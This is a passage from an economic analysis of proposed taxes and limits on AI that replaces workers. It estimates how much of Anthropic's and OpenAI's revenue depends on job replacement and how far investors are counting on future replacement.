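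The US tax system may already push employers toward automation. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax rate at 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. It cites research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this gap has led companies to automate work that machines do little or no better than people. If they are right, a job-protection program funded by higher payroll taxes would make automation more attractive. Rajan, who also thinks the tax system favors AI over workers, would narrow the gap with a token tax that starts low and rises with experience.

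Michel, an economist at the Cato Institute, disputes the gap between taxes on labor and equipment. He says the low figure for equipment comes largely from mishandling the timing of tax deductions, and that since 2025 firms can deduct equipment costs immediately, as they do wages. He also argues that the employer's payroll tax adds little to labor costs because workers bear most of it through lower pay. That argument is weaker for a sudden new charge, because employers can't quickly lower the pay of their current workers. Even if Michel is right about existing taxes, a dismissal rule could still discourage hiring.

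### Slower growth as a reason to reject limits

Many economists and commentators agree that restricting or taxing AI would reduce investment in it, and oppose such policies for that reason. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht accepts that the tax would slow automation but doesn't consider that sensible, though he thinks it might suit someone who just wants less AI.

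Albrecht's main objection is based on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should avoid taxing goods that firms use to make other goods. A drug company that pays a tax on computing might go back to slower laboratory tests even where computing would use fewer resources, so the country would get fewer drugs for the same effort. A tax on the finished drugs could raise the same money without changing how the company makes them. Albrecht adds that taxing data centers would reduce investment in them and lower workers' wages by reducing productivity. He also considers whether governments should subsidize computing, since each chipmaker's experience may lower costs for others, but he doubts that anyone knows enough to set the subsidy well.

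ITIF describes the potential loss in terms of national productivity. The Congressional Budget Office expects US labor productivity to grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, while in the 1960s it often grew by more than 3 percent. Over ten years, growth of 3 percent instead of 1.4 would leave output per hour about 17 percent higher. ITIF expects AI to play a central part in any such recovery, but doesn't estimate how much of that gain a tax would prevent. It also says that at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. If so, a limit only on replacing workers would do much less harm to growth than a tax on all computing, and would take less money from AI developers.

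Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, also object that taxes on tokens or compute penalize firms for adopting new technology. They suggest that labor-saving AI could shorten the working week instead of causing unemployment. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns of harm to American productivity and competitiveness, and cites Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

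Korinek and Lockwood are less opposed to taxing AI when consumers buy it. Brookings' *Future tax policy* says that such taxes needn't deter business investment, provided they exempt sales from one business to another. But the exemption would protect AI investment by leaving purchases that replace workers untaxed, such as when a call center buys AI to replace its agents.

Most of these objections concern taxes, but Mises Wire's *AI, Creative Destruction, and the Politicization of Economic Change* criticizes job protection itself. It describes reports that Chinese regulators warned employers not to cut jobs as they adopted AI, after some firms estimated that full adoption could eliminate 30 percent or more of their positions. The article argues that if AI lets six people do the work of ten, making the firm keep all ten raises its costs, and that across an economy this reduces investment and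 slows innovation. It doesn't distinguish investment by employers from investment in AI models. A firm under pressure both to adopt AI and to keep its staff would still pay the AI company, though it might pay less without the wage savings.

The Bloomberg editorial reprinted in Gulf Today argues that governments can't block AI that replaces workers without also blocking AI that helps them, because automating one task often frees a worker for others. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which made branches cheaper for banks to run, so they opened more and moved tellers into customer service. A rule that kept cash machines out to protect tellers might have prevented those new jobs. If limits on AI also blocked helpful uses, they would reduce growth and AI revenue more than lawmakers intended.

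Someone who fears frontier AI can accept most of Albrecht's economics and still support a limit, because his analysis doesn't account for the risk of catastrophe. But a broad compute tax would be a costly way to reduce that risk, because it would also slow growth in uses such as fraud detection and weather forecasting, which ITIF says a compute tax would make more expensive.

The critics' objections also partly conflict. If a compute tax merely moved data centers to Canada, American firms could keep buying AI from there and retain most of the productivity gains. If the tax applied to American users' computing wherever it took place, it would harm productivity more but give companies less reason to move.

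A government that needs revenue may also choose a tax that barely slows AI. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks what the government can tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They say a compute tax would discourage the training that makes models better, but a tax on true windfall profits would leave investment intact. Similarly, in the two-company contest, a 20 percent tax on the winner's prize cuts each company's spending from 25 to 20, while a 20 percent tax on profit after spending, with 20 percent of losses refunded, leaves it at 25.

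## How much of today's AI revenue comes from replacing workers

The example in which a limit blocked a fifth of an AI company's sales used an invented fraction. The real fraction depends on how much customers pay for AI in order to employ fewer people. Published figures for Anthropic and OpenAI divide revenue between businesses and consumers, or between usage fees and subscriptions. They don't show how customers' staffing changed, so any estimate has to start with who is paying and what they buy.

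### Who pays Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic updated its October filing for investors on November 2 with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

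OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the figure to a person familiar with a call to investors. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the same number in an interview, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

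Friar said that businesses and consumers each supply about half of OpenAI's revenue. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that business revenue doubled during the quarter while consumer revenue grew 20 percent. These figures imply that business sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer sales from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Businesses therefore supplied roughly three quarters of the growth.

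The consumer half of OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions and advertising. 孙 reports nearly 100 million paying users, and advertising revenue that had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. If advertising brought in about $250 million during the quarter, the average subscriber paid $16 to $18 a month. Little of that money can come from employers cutting staff. Some subscribers do use their accounts for work. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a will may not hire a lawyer, but a rule that applies to employers wouldn't affect that choice.

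Anthropic depends much more on businesses. Kahn found that about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in first-half revenue came from enterprise customers that pay by usage. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts usage fees at 79 percent of revenue for the first nine months and subscriptions at 21 percent. Employers buy some of those subscriptions as team plans, so the business share is probably above 79 percent.

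Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of large accounts. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers bringing in more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Sacra calculates that these customers supplied $26.1 billion over those twelve months, or 74 percent of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

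Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $8.3 billion. That averages $1.7 billion each, a rate of about $2.2 billion a year. At the invented call center's price of $30,000 a year for each agent replaced, a customer spending that much would have to be replacing about 74,000 people. It seems more likely that several of the five are technology companies that build Anthropic's models into their own products. In that case, whether the revenue depends on replacing workers is determined by how the buyers of those products use them.

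A further 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's nine-month revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times and trains another model on the answers. A limit on replacing workers would not affect those sales.

### A very small part of customers' costs

Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried reports that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 percent of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Whether they could have replaced many workers at that level of spending depends on the price of AI.

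Suppose a company has $30 billion in annual expenses, including $6 billion to employ 60,000 people at $100,000 each. If it spent 0.1 percent of its expenses on Anthropic, it would pay $30 million a year. If AI costs 60 cents for every dollar of wages it replaces, as at the call center that paid $3 per contact instead of $5, that $30 million would replace 500 people, fewer than 1 percent of the staff. The company could cut that many jobs in a few weeks by not filling vacancies. If AI costs 2 cents per dollar of wages, as it would at 10 cents per contact instead of $5, the same $30 million could cover the work of 15,000 people, a quarter of the staff.

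The second case would be easy to see in a company's accounts, and nothing suggests that it is typical. But the calculation shows why a small AI bill is weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced, and that a rule could save many jobs while costing an AI company very little revenue if the AI that would have replaced those workers was cheap.

### Counting sales through cloud partners

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable, because both companies sell partly through cloud providers and count those sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense (gross counting). OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales (net counting). *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that both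 methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

About 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue passed through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11 percent in 2023. Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. OpenAI has told investors and staff that counting these sales gross inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it is the principal in the sales and is following established accounting standards. Both positions appear in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting of an earlier, confidential version of the filing.

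If half of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue came through cloud companies on the same terms, net counting would lower it from $17 billion to about $15.6 billion. The adjustment to OpenAI's figure is much larger. Its annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion in October by its own method. A $70 billion figure that circulated in September was an attempt to restate it by Anthropic's method. The gap suggests that partners keep a larger share of the price when they sell OpenAI's models. However, *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that investors who tried to convert the figures found they lacked the information to do it accurately.

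Net revenue is the better guide to what a developer can spend on training, because the developer never receives the partner's cut. Gross revenue is closer to what customers pay for AI, including AI that replaces workers. If the missing $20 billion a year consists of sales to businesses, as most cloud sales probably do, using gross revenue also raises businesses' share of spending on OpenAI's models from half to nearly two thirds.

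Annualized revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company took in during the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for the year was only about $4.6 billion. OpenAI reportedly expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the annualized figure it hoped to reach by December. The safest base for a calculation is the companies' combined revenue in the latest quarter, which was $27 billion, or $108 billion over a year at the same pace.

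### What businesses buy

Anthropic sells businesses direct access to its models, a coding agent called Claude Code, and an agent for office work called Claude Cowork. These agents are software that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. In its IPO filing, Anthropic calls such agents "Virtual Collaborators" and describes them as systems that "work alongside humans" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to prefer that description to one about replacing people. Claude Code plans, writes, tests and corrects software, which is a large part of what programmers do.

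According to 东方财富网, Friar credited OpenAI's recent business growth to coding, cybersecurity products and the gradual introduction of Dots, OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times also mentions aggressive price cuts and agents that help customers automate work.

Coding is probably the main case in which customers spend heavily on AI for work that people were recently paid to do. But the same revenue could come from a software company that employs fewer programmers, one that keeps them all and finishes projects delayed for years, or one that keeps them all but hires fewer graduates.

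Office work outside coding brings in much less revenue per person. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month, or under $900 a year, for each user of Anthropic's enterprise plan who doesn't write code, Rijo reports. For an employee who costs $50,000 a year, the tool pays for itself if it saves about 45 minutes in a 40-hour week. An employer can justify that purchase without dismissing anyone, and each account is used by a worker. Those workers may be covering for colleagues who have left, but a ban on replacement would probably leave most of this revenue in place.

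Sales to other software companies are harder to classify. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which sells contract-review software and bought AI models from Anthropic. After Anthropic launched a competing legal product, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI. This shifted revenue from Anthropic to OpenAI, but it need not have changed the number of lawyers or paralegals who review contracts. An AI developer can see how much text its models process for a company like Spellbook, but usually not whether that company's law firm customers have cut staff.

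Some customers also buy work that nobody would have done before. Anthropic reported in September that about 950 of its agents spent 21 hours searching biological datasets and helped identify an enzyme system. They used 210 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. At the list prices Sacra gives for Claude Opus 5.5, the tokens would cost between $840 and $4,200, or at most about 20 cents for each hour that an agent worked. This was Anthropic's own research, but a drug company could buy the same kind of search. The company probably would not have paid people for 20,000 hours of such work, so the purchase would replace few workers, if any. Another likely case is checking old code for security flaws that no one had time to look for.

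### Why handing over a task need not cost a job

AI companies can sort the uses of their models into automated use, where a person hands over a whole task, and assisted use, where the person works on the task with the model. The automated share of use does not measure the share of revenue that comes from replacing workers, because a job usually consists of many tasks and records of use show only individual tasks.

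A clerk might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week matching invoices to orders until an AI system takes over the matching completely. If the firm has only one clerk, it still needs someone for the other 30 hours. A firm with 20 such clerks saves 200 hours a week, which is the work of five people, and could dismiss five or wait for them to leave. The task appears as fully automated in the usage records for both firms. The AI company also earns the same amount per clerk from both, but only the larger firm can easily use the saved time to cut jobs.

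In one example from Anthropic's filing, NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write driving commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars, which produced the first drive planned by AI. The task was fully delegated, but there is no sign that anyone lost a job. The engineers presumably had plenty of other work on the mission.

Working faster can also bring in more business. Sacra cites a report by the consulting firm PwC that AI cut one insurance underwriting process, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a risk and at what price, from 10 weeks to 10 days. These figures measure how long customers waited, not how many hours underwriters worked, and files may have sat untouched for much of the 10 weeks. An insurer that answers in 10 days might win enough new business to keep all its underwriters busy, or it might handle the same business with fewer underwriters.

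Usage records can also understate replacement. The call center's software for drafting replies could let it lay off half of its agents, yet this use would be recorded as assistance. The automated share of use could therefore be higher or lower than the share of revenue that depends on replacing workers. It would be more informative to track the same employers' AI spending and hiring for several years and compare the results with those of similar employers that bought less AI.

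### What employers say about job cuts

Employers could in principle answer this question by reporting which jobs they cut because of AI. Gartner's survey of customer service leaders doesn't provide that information, because its layoff figure counts leaders rather than jobs and combines cuts already made with cuts that might never happen.

Layoff announcements give the number of jobs cut, but employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may find it less embarrassing to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Some companies also cut staff to help pay for data centers. AI is the reason for those cuts, but no AI system has taken over the work, so no AI company earns revenue from doing it.

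Other incentives lead employers to underreport job losses from AI. Blaming AI for layoffs may provoke a union, alarm the remaining staff or attract lawmakers' attention. An employer may also have no layoffs to announce because it left vacancies unfilled or let a contract with an outside call center lapse. The call center then lays people off and cites the loss of a client. Even an honest manager may not know whether the company would have hired more people without the AI software.

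A notice rule requiring employers to report jobs lost to AI could make the count even less reliable. If employers expected a tax or a ban to follow, they would have a stronger reason to attribute the losses to something else.

### Converting jobs into revenue

Converting even a perfect count of lost jobs into revenue requires knowing how much an employer pays the AI company for each job replaced. The table shows what share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, at $108 billion a year, would come from replacing workers under different assumptions. The jobs are those that the two companies' AI now does anywhere in the world, including jobs that employers never filled. The $30,000 column uses the call center's price of $3 per contact, and the $1,000 column uses 10 cents per contact.

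| Jobs replaced | AI spending of $1,000 per job | AI spending of $10,000 per job | AI spending of $30,000 per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 500,000 | 0.5 percent | 4.6 percent | 13.9 percent |
| 1 million | 0.9 percent | 9.3 percent | 27.8 percent |
| 3 million | 2.8 percent | 27.8 percent | 83.3 percent |

Revenue from replacing workers depends as much on what AI developers charge as on how many jobs are replaced. A million replaced jobs could account for more than a quarter of revenue or less than a hundredth of it, depending on the price. Developers are cutting prices quickly. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with the previous model, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's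 GPT-6.1 Sol costs about a fifth as much per task as GPT-6 Astra on a coding test where the two perform equally well, according to 孙. If an employer has already replaced 100 people and its workload stays the same, each price cut reduces what the AI company earns from those jobs. Total revenue still grew because customers used much more AI.

The table leaves out other sellers. An employer might replace workers with a model from Google, or with one that anyone can download, and pay Anthropic and OpenAI nothing. If the employer buys AI through a software firm, that firm may also keep much of the money. Both would reduce how much the two companies earn per lost job.

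### How wide the range is

The accounts allow a rough upper limit on the share of revenue that comes from replacing workers. OpenAI earned about $5 billion from businesses in the latest quarter, half its revenue. If 79 percent of Anthropic's $17 billion came from usage fees, as in the first nine months, and businesses paid all of those fees, the total is $18.4 billion, or 68 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. Counting every Anthropic subscription as a business purchase raises the share to 81 percent. Counting OpenAI's partner sales gross would add another two to four percentage points. The limit excludes consumers who use AI instead of paying a professional, but most rules on employers wouldn't cover them either.

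The true share must be well below that, because the limit treats every business purchase as a replacement for workers. It includes office tools at $75 a month, searches that no one would have paid people to do, and purchases by customers who may be copying Anthropic's models. For half of the two companies' combined revenue to come from replacing workers, their AI would have to be doing 1.8 million people's jobs if customers paid $30,000 per job, or 5.4 million if they paid $10,000. For a tenth of revenue, it would have to be doing 360,000 people's jobs at the higher price.

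The lower limit is harder to set. Some employers have clearly bought AI to employ fewer people, so the share of revenue from replacing workers is above zero, but company accounts don't show whether it is 5 percent or 40. Judging by the mix of customers, the share seems more likely to be under half than over, since much of the revenue comes from consumers and from purchases that pay for themselves without job cuts. The upper limit is rising, because business sales supplied most of OpenAI's growth in the latest quarter.

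The effect of a limit now would depend heavily on how much revenue comes from replacing workers, which is uncertain. If a tenth of current revenue does, a complete ban that took effect everywhere at once would cost the two companies about $11 billion a year. If 40 percent does, it would cost them about $43 billion a year. Either loss would be smaller if they sold the same customers AI for permitted uses.

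## How far investors are counting on future replacement

Probably less than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current revenue comes from replacing workers. But a data center ordered today will serve customers for years, so its investors care more about future revenue. If they expect much of that to come from replacing workers, a limit on replacement could reduce investment even if it blocked few current sales.

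### Market estimates based on wages

AI companies have encouraged that expectation by sizing their market according to the value of human work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 in its October filing and described its opportunity as expanding that amount. If Parekh's paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic isn't telling investors that it will take over the existing $40 trillion.

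The figure reported before the filing was lower and more clearly about replacing workers. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic would claim an addressable market of more than $30 trillion. An addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would earn if it captured the entire market it claims to serve. Anthropic reached the number by counting the work AI models could complete rather than what companies spend on software, as Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had already claimed $28.5 trillion in its own filing. The Daily AI Digest attributes $26.5 trillion of that to AI, and *Portents Of Doom* (2026) reports that business applications of AI alone make up $22.7 trillion, or about 70 percent of US economic output.

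According to the Daily AI Digest, Anthropic's method comes from the company's own research, which estimates which of about 20,000 job tasks in a US Labor Department database AI could in theory do. The market size is then the total pay for the tasks AI could do. The invented call center shows how far such a figure can be from revenue. If AI could in theory do 90 percent of its agents' work, the center's $10 million wage bill would add $9 million to the addressable market. In the earlier example, the AI company collected $3 million from the center at $3 per contact, and only $100,000 at 10 cents.

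Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, says in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026) that professional investors treat the $30 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from a company's current markets, contracts and planned products over the next five years or so. He thinks small investors are more likely to take it at face value. The estimate also has unflattering precedents. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting travel in every personal car and on all public transport, and WeWork claimed $3 trillion in a share offering it later abandoned. By comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, together took in $2.4 trillion last year, according to Dina.

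Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specializes in valuing companies, is blunter in his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* He calls the addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and a $22 trillion estimate for xAI "more hallucination than estimate".

### What the share price requires

Even investors who ignore the market estimate have to pay the share price, which implies a great deal of future revenue. Damodaran calculates how much in his slides, using a rumored Anthropic valuation of $2 trillion. If investors require 10 percent a year and receive no dividends, the company has to be worth about $5.2 trillion after ten years. Damodaran assumes that it keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit after tax, and finds that it would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. Its profit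 would then be $360 billion, and its value about 14 times that. If the market took 15 years to mature, the company would need close to $2 trillion of revenue a year. The research firm New Constructs also used a different method to calculate that a $2 trillion price requires profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, and thinks Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*.

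According to 董, Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion after it filed, assuming that its revenue approaches $1 trillion by 2036. His worst case was $200 billion and his best was $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's November 10 filing sought a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, so buyers at that price need something like his central forecast to come true. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) doubts that anyone can make such a forecast, because no one knows what the AI industry will look like in five years and the inputs matter far more than the mathematics.

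The revenue needed over ten years is much larger than Anthropic's near-term target. Nolan reports that the company aims for almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, about three times its current pace. Employers now pay roughly $900 a year for each office worker who uses its tools. At that price, Anthropic could reach its target with 220 million users, and its coding products already bring in much more per person. It could plausibly do so without replacing many workers. Earning $1 trillion from office tools at the same price would take 1.1 billion users. Without that many users, revenue per worker would have to rise a lot, and selling AI as a replacement is one way to raise it.

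### What the spending implies about productivity

Spending is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much more productive AI must have made these firms' equipment to justify the spending. They assume that the investment just breaks even, meaning it earns only the return investors require. If the firms expect to do better, they must be counting on a larger productivity gain.

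The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the firms must have owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 their spending adds up to $2,452 billion, using company forecasts for 2026 and the paper's own estimates for 2027. Suppose the firms expanded their equipment to *x* times its old value in the first year and then kept it there. In billions of dollars, they would spend:

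- 155 to replace what wore out in the first year
- 620 × (*x* − 1) to expand
- 155 × *x* in each of the next three years to replace what wore out

The total is 620 × (1.75*x* − 0.75), which equals $2,452 billion when *x* is about 2.7. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so productivity must have risen by the same factor. The required return cancels out because it is the same before and after the expansion. The 2027 figure matters more, since the factor would be about 2.4 if spending that year only matched 2026.

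The 2.7-fold increase in productivity applies only to what Wachter and Wachter call the AI sector, not to the whole economy. They measure that sector by these five firms' capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud services. It produced about 3 percent of the economy's output before the boom. Multiplying that share by 2.7 adds about 5 percentage points to GDP, which is their estimate of the extra growth by 2030 if no further breakthrough arrives. With two more breakthroughs of the same size, the extra growth would reach 58 points.

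Even 5 points is far above Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which Wachter and Wachter use for comparison. He expected AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He started with the work people already do, estimated how much of it AI could do profitably, and added up the savings. Wachter and Wachter start from what firms spend, which reflects anything the firms hope to sell, including products that don't exist yet. Part of the gap also comes from the difference in measures rather than a disagreement about AI, because GDP includes growth from adding more equipment and total factor productivity doesn't.

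The firms could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter say their method identifies the boom that managers believe in, and that the spending may be a bubble like the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s. Competing firms may also each invest in the expectation of a market share that they can't all get, in which case total spending exaggerates what they jointly expect from AI. Apollo's chief economist saw no sign by October of AI boosting productivity growth, and no financial payoff for US companies outside technology, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). The investment could still pay off in later years, but so far there is little support for it in the results of the customers who are supposed to pay for it.

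A productivity boom doesn't have to replace anyone, either. Wachter and Wachter don't estimate job losses, and they assume that wages adjust smoothly. They model Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million AI workers who join the existing workforce and each produce $175,000 a year, adding $52 trillion to annual output. Output would rise by less if employers dismissed people instead and those people found no other work.

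The model can still give a rough idea of how a limit would affect investment, though Wachter and Wachter don't use it that way. If a limit reduced what the AI sector earned on each unit of output by 10 percent, the amount of equipment worth owning would fall by about 15 percent under their assumptions. Firms would have to shrink until the remaining data centers were scarce enough to earn the required return again.

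### Revenue needed to repay the build-out

Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent a year after inflation and a useful life of four years for chips and servers, which therefore lose a quarter of their value annually. Each $100 of equipment then has to bring in $40 a year after running costs. After the expansion, the five firms would own nearly $1.7 trillion of equipment, which would have to earn about $670 billion a year. If the equipment lasted six years, that figure would fall to about $530 billion. With a four-year life but a required return of 10 percent, it would be about $580 billion.

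Revenue would have to be much higher than those earnings. Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector's total output at about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027, including these firms' ordinary business from before the boom. The consulting firm Bain estimated that AI will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on compute, and expected the industry to fall $800 billion short, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune doesn't give the return or chip life Bain assumed, and changing the chip life by two years was enough to move the earnings target above by a fifth.

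PIMCO, a large bond investor, estimated how much new data centers could earn if customers used all their capacity. By its 2025 figures, $200 billion of servers could handle 4.9 billion monthly users, who would pay about $1.2 trillion a year at a plausible price of $20 a month each. The data centers' owners might need more or less than that to break even.

All of these numbers are far above the $108 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI earn at their current pace. Some of the difference will come from cloud services and advertising. But investors clearly expect customers to pay for AI on a scale unprecedented in software.

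### Reasons for building more

Cloud companies rarely have to say whether their customers will replace workers, because they sell computing to whoever wants it. Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimates on company disclosures through the first half of 2026. The table lists the main grounds they found for each company and the source of money each appears to rely on.

| Company | Main grounds for more spending in 2027 | Who would have to pay |
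|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use 7 gigawatts of its own AI chips | AI developers |
| Alphabet | Contracts to supply its AI chips, with most of the revenue due in 2027 | Buyers of the chips |
| Microsoft | Leases on data centers not yet in use, up from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion in nine months | Unclear from the leases |
| Meta | A plan to keep increasing investment alongside its Superintelligence Labs | Mostly advertisers, unless new products succeed |
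| Oracle | A revenue forecast of $90 billion for its 2027 fiscal year, up from $67 billion | Cloud customers |

Contracted demand is the most common reason given, and labor savings aren't mentioned. This is weaker evidence than it looks that investment doesn't depend on replacing workers. Amazon has a contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic will have to seek the money from employers and investors. Torsten Slok, the economist at Apollo, argued in August that AI profits "are currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*. If he is right, a cloud company's contract is much better evidence that someone has raised money than that the final customers will want the computing.

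Fortune reports that Oracle has data center leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its customers often sign five-year contracts. Oracle is therefore betting on demand a decade from now, after many of its current contracts will have ended. Meta is the clearest exception among the five companies, because it can use the computing to improve advertising and its own products. A limit on replacing workers at other companies would have little effect on that part of its business.

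### How much depends on replacement

A pitch based on wages shows that AI companies compare their products with labor, but not that they need employers to cut labor. Brunicki describes the market for AI that completes whole pieces of work as "essentially the labor market for that work output", but AI could do that work in addition to what people already do. Uber's estimate included trips people made in their own cars, and a new Uber trip could replace one of those, replace a taxi ride or be a trip nobody would otherwise have taken.

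Suppose AI companies need $1 trillion a year from knowledge work, and the $40 trillion in Anthropic's filing is roughly what that work costs employers. If AI costs 60 cents for every dollar of wages it replaces, as at the call center paying $3 per contact, AI companies would have to replace about 4 percent of all knowledge work. If competition drives the price down to 2 cents per dollar, replacing every knowledge worker in the world would bring in only $800 billion. Replacement can support today's share prices only if AI stays fairly expensive. Fortune reports that competition from freely downloadable models is cutting the price of running AI by an estimated 30 to 50 percent a year, which suggests it may not.

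The companies could also reach $1 trillion without replacing anyone. If AI raised the value of knowledge work by 10 percent, employers would gain $4 trillion, and AI companies would need to collect a quarter of it. PIMCO calculates that if labor savings were AI's only benefit, workers' share of national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points for customers to justify paying $1.2 trillion a year. That share fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when outsourcing shrank US manufacturing. PIMCO thinks valuations are instead based on the expectation that much of AI's value will come from new ideas, products and technologies. Software is a likely early example. *How much more software do we really need?* says the answer is "probably a lot", though not necessarily the kinds that have made money so far. If so, programmers could keep their jobs while spending on coding agents grew.

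Anthropic's filing also describes a plan that has little to do with customers' wages. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of that plan as AI that helps build better AI, and reports that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe that may value compute for research even when current sales disappoint. But better models must eventually earn money, and they would also be better at doing people's jobs.

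I think the evidence best supports the view that investors can do reasonably well if AI replaces few workers, but are counting on more replacement for their best outcomes.

 Damodaran's slides point the same way: the scenarios with the largest AI market are also those with significant job losses, including in high-paying work.

Suppose an investor gives Damodaran's best case of $1.5 trillion a 25 percent chance, his central forecast of $1 trillion a 50 percent chance, and his worst case of $200 billion a 25 percent chance. These odds are invented for illustration, and they give expected revenue of $925 billion. If a limit on replacing workers reduced the best case to $1 trillion, expected revenue would fall to $800 billion, or by about 14 percent. The same percentage fall in earnings would stop the weaker of the two data center projects described earlier, but not the stronger one.

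Some investors may have already factored in limits on replacing workers with AI. Damodaran expects fear of replacement to lead to rules that preserve jobs even where AI has made them obsolete, and in some countries to requirements that employers keep paying displaced workers for long periods. The more widely investors share that expectation, the less a new law would surprise them, and the smaller any further cut in spending would be when it passed.

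Share prices are a poor measure of how far investors expect AI to replace workers. US technology shares rose the day after the November 3 elections, then the Nasdaq fell by nearly 6 percent the next day. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, treats the election results as a catalyst, but the fall alone doesn't show whether investors feared job rules or doubted AI spending in general. He also argues that the interests of companies grouped together as AI stocks are starting to diverge. A limit on replacing workers would probably hurt companies selling AI products before it hurt chipmakers, because chipmakers are paid when a data center is built, while companies selling AI products need customers for years afterwards.

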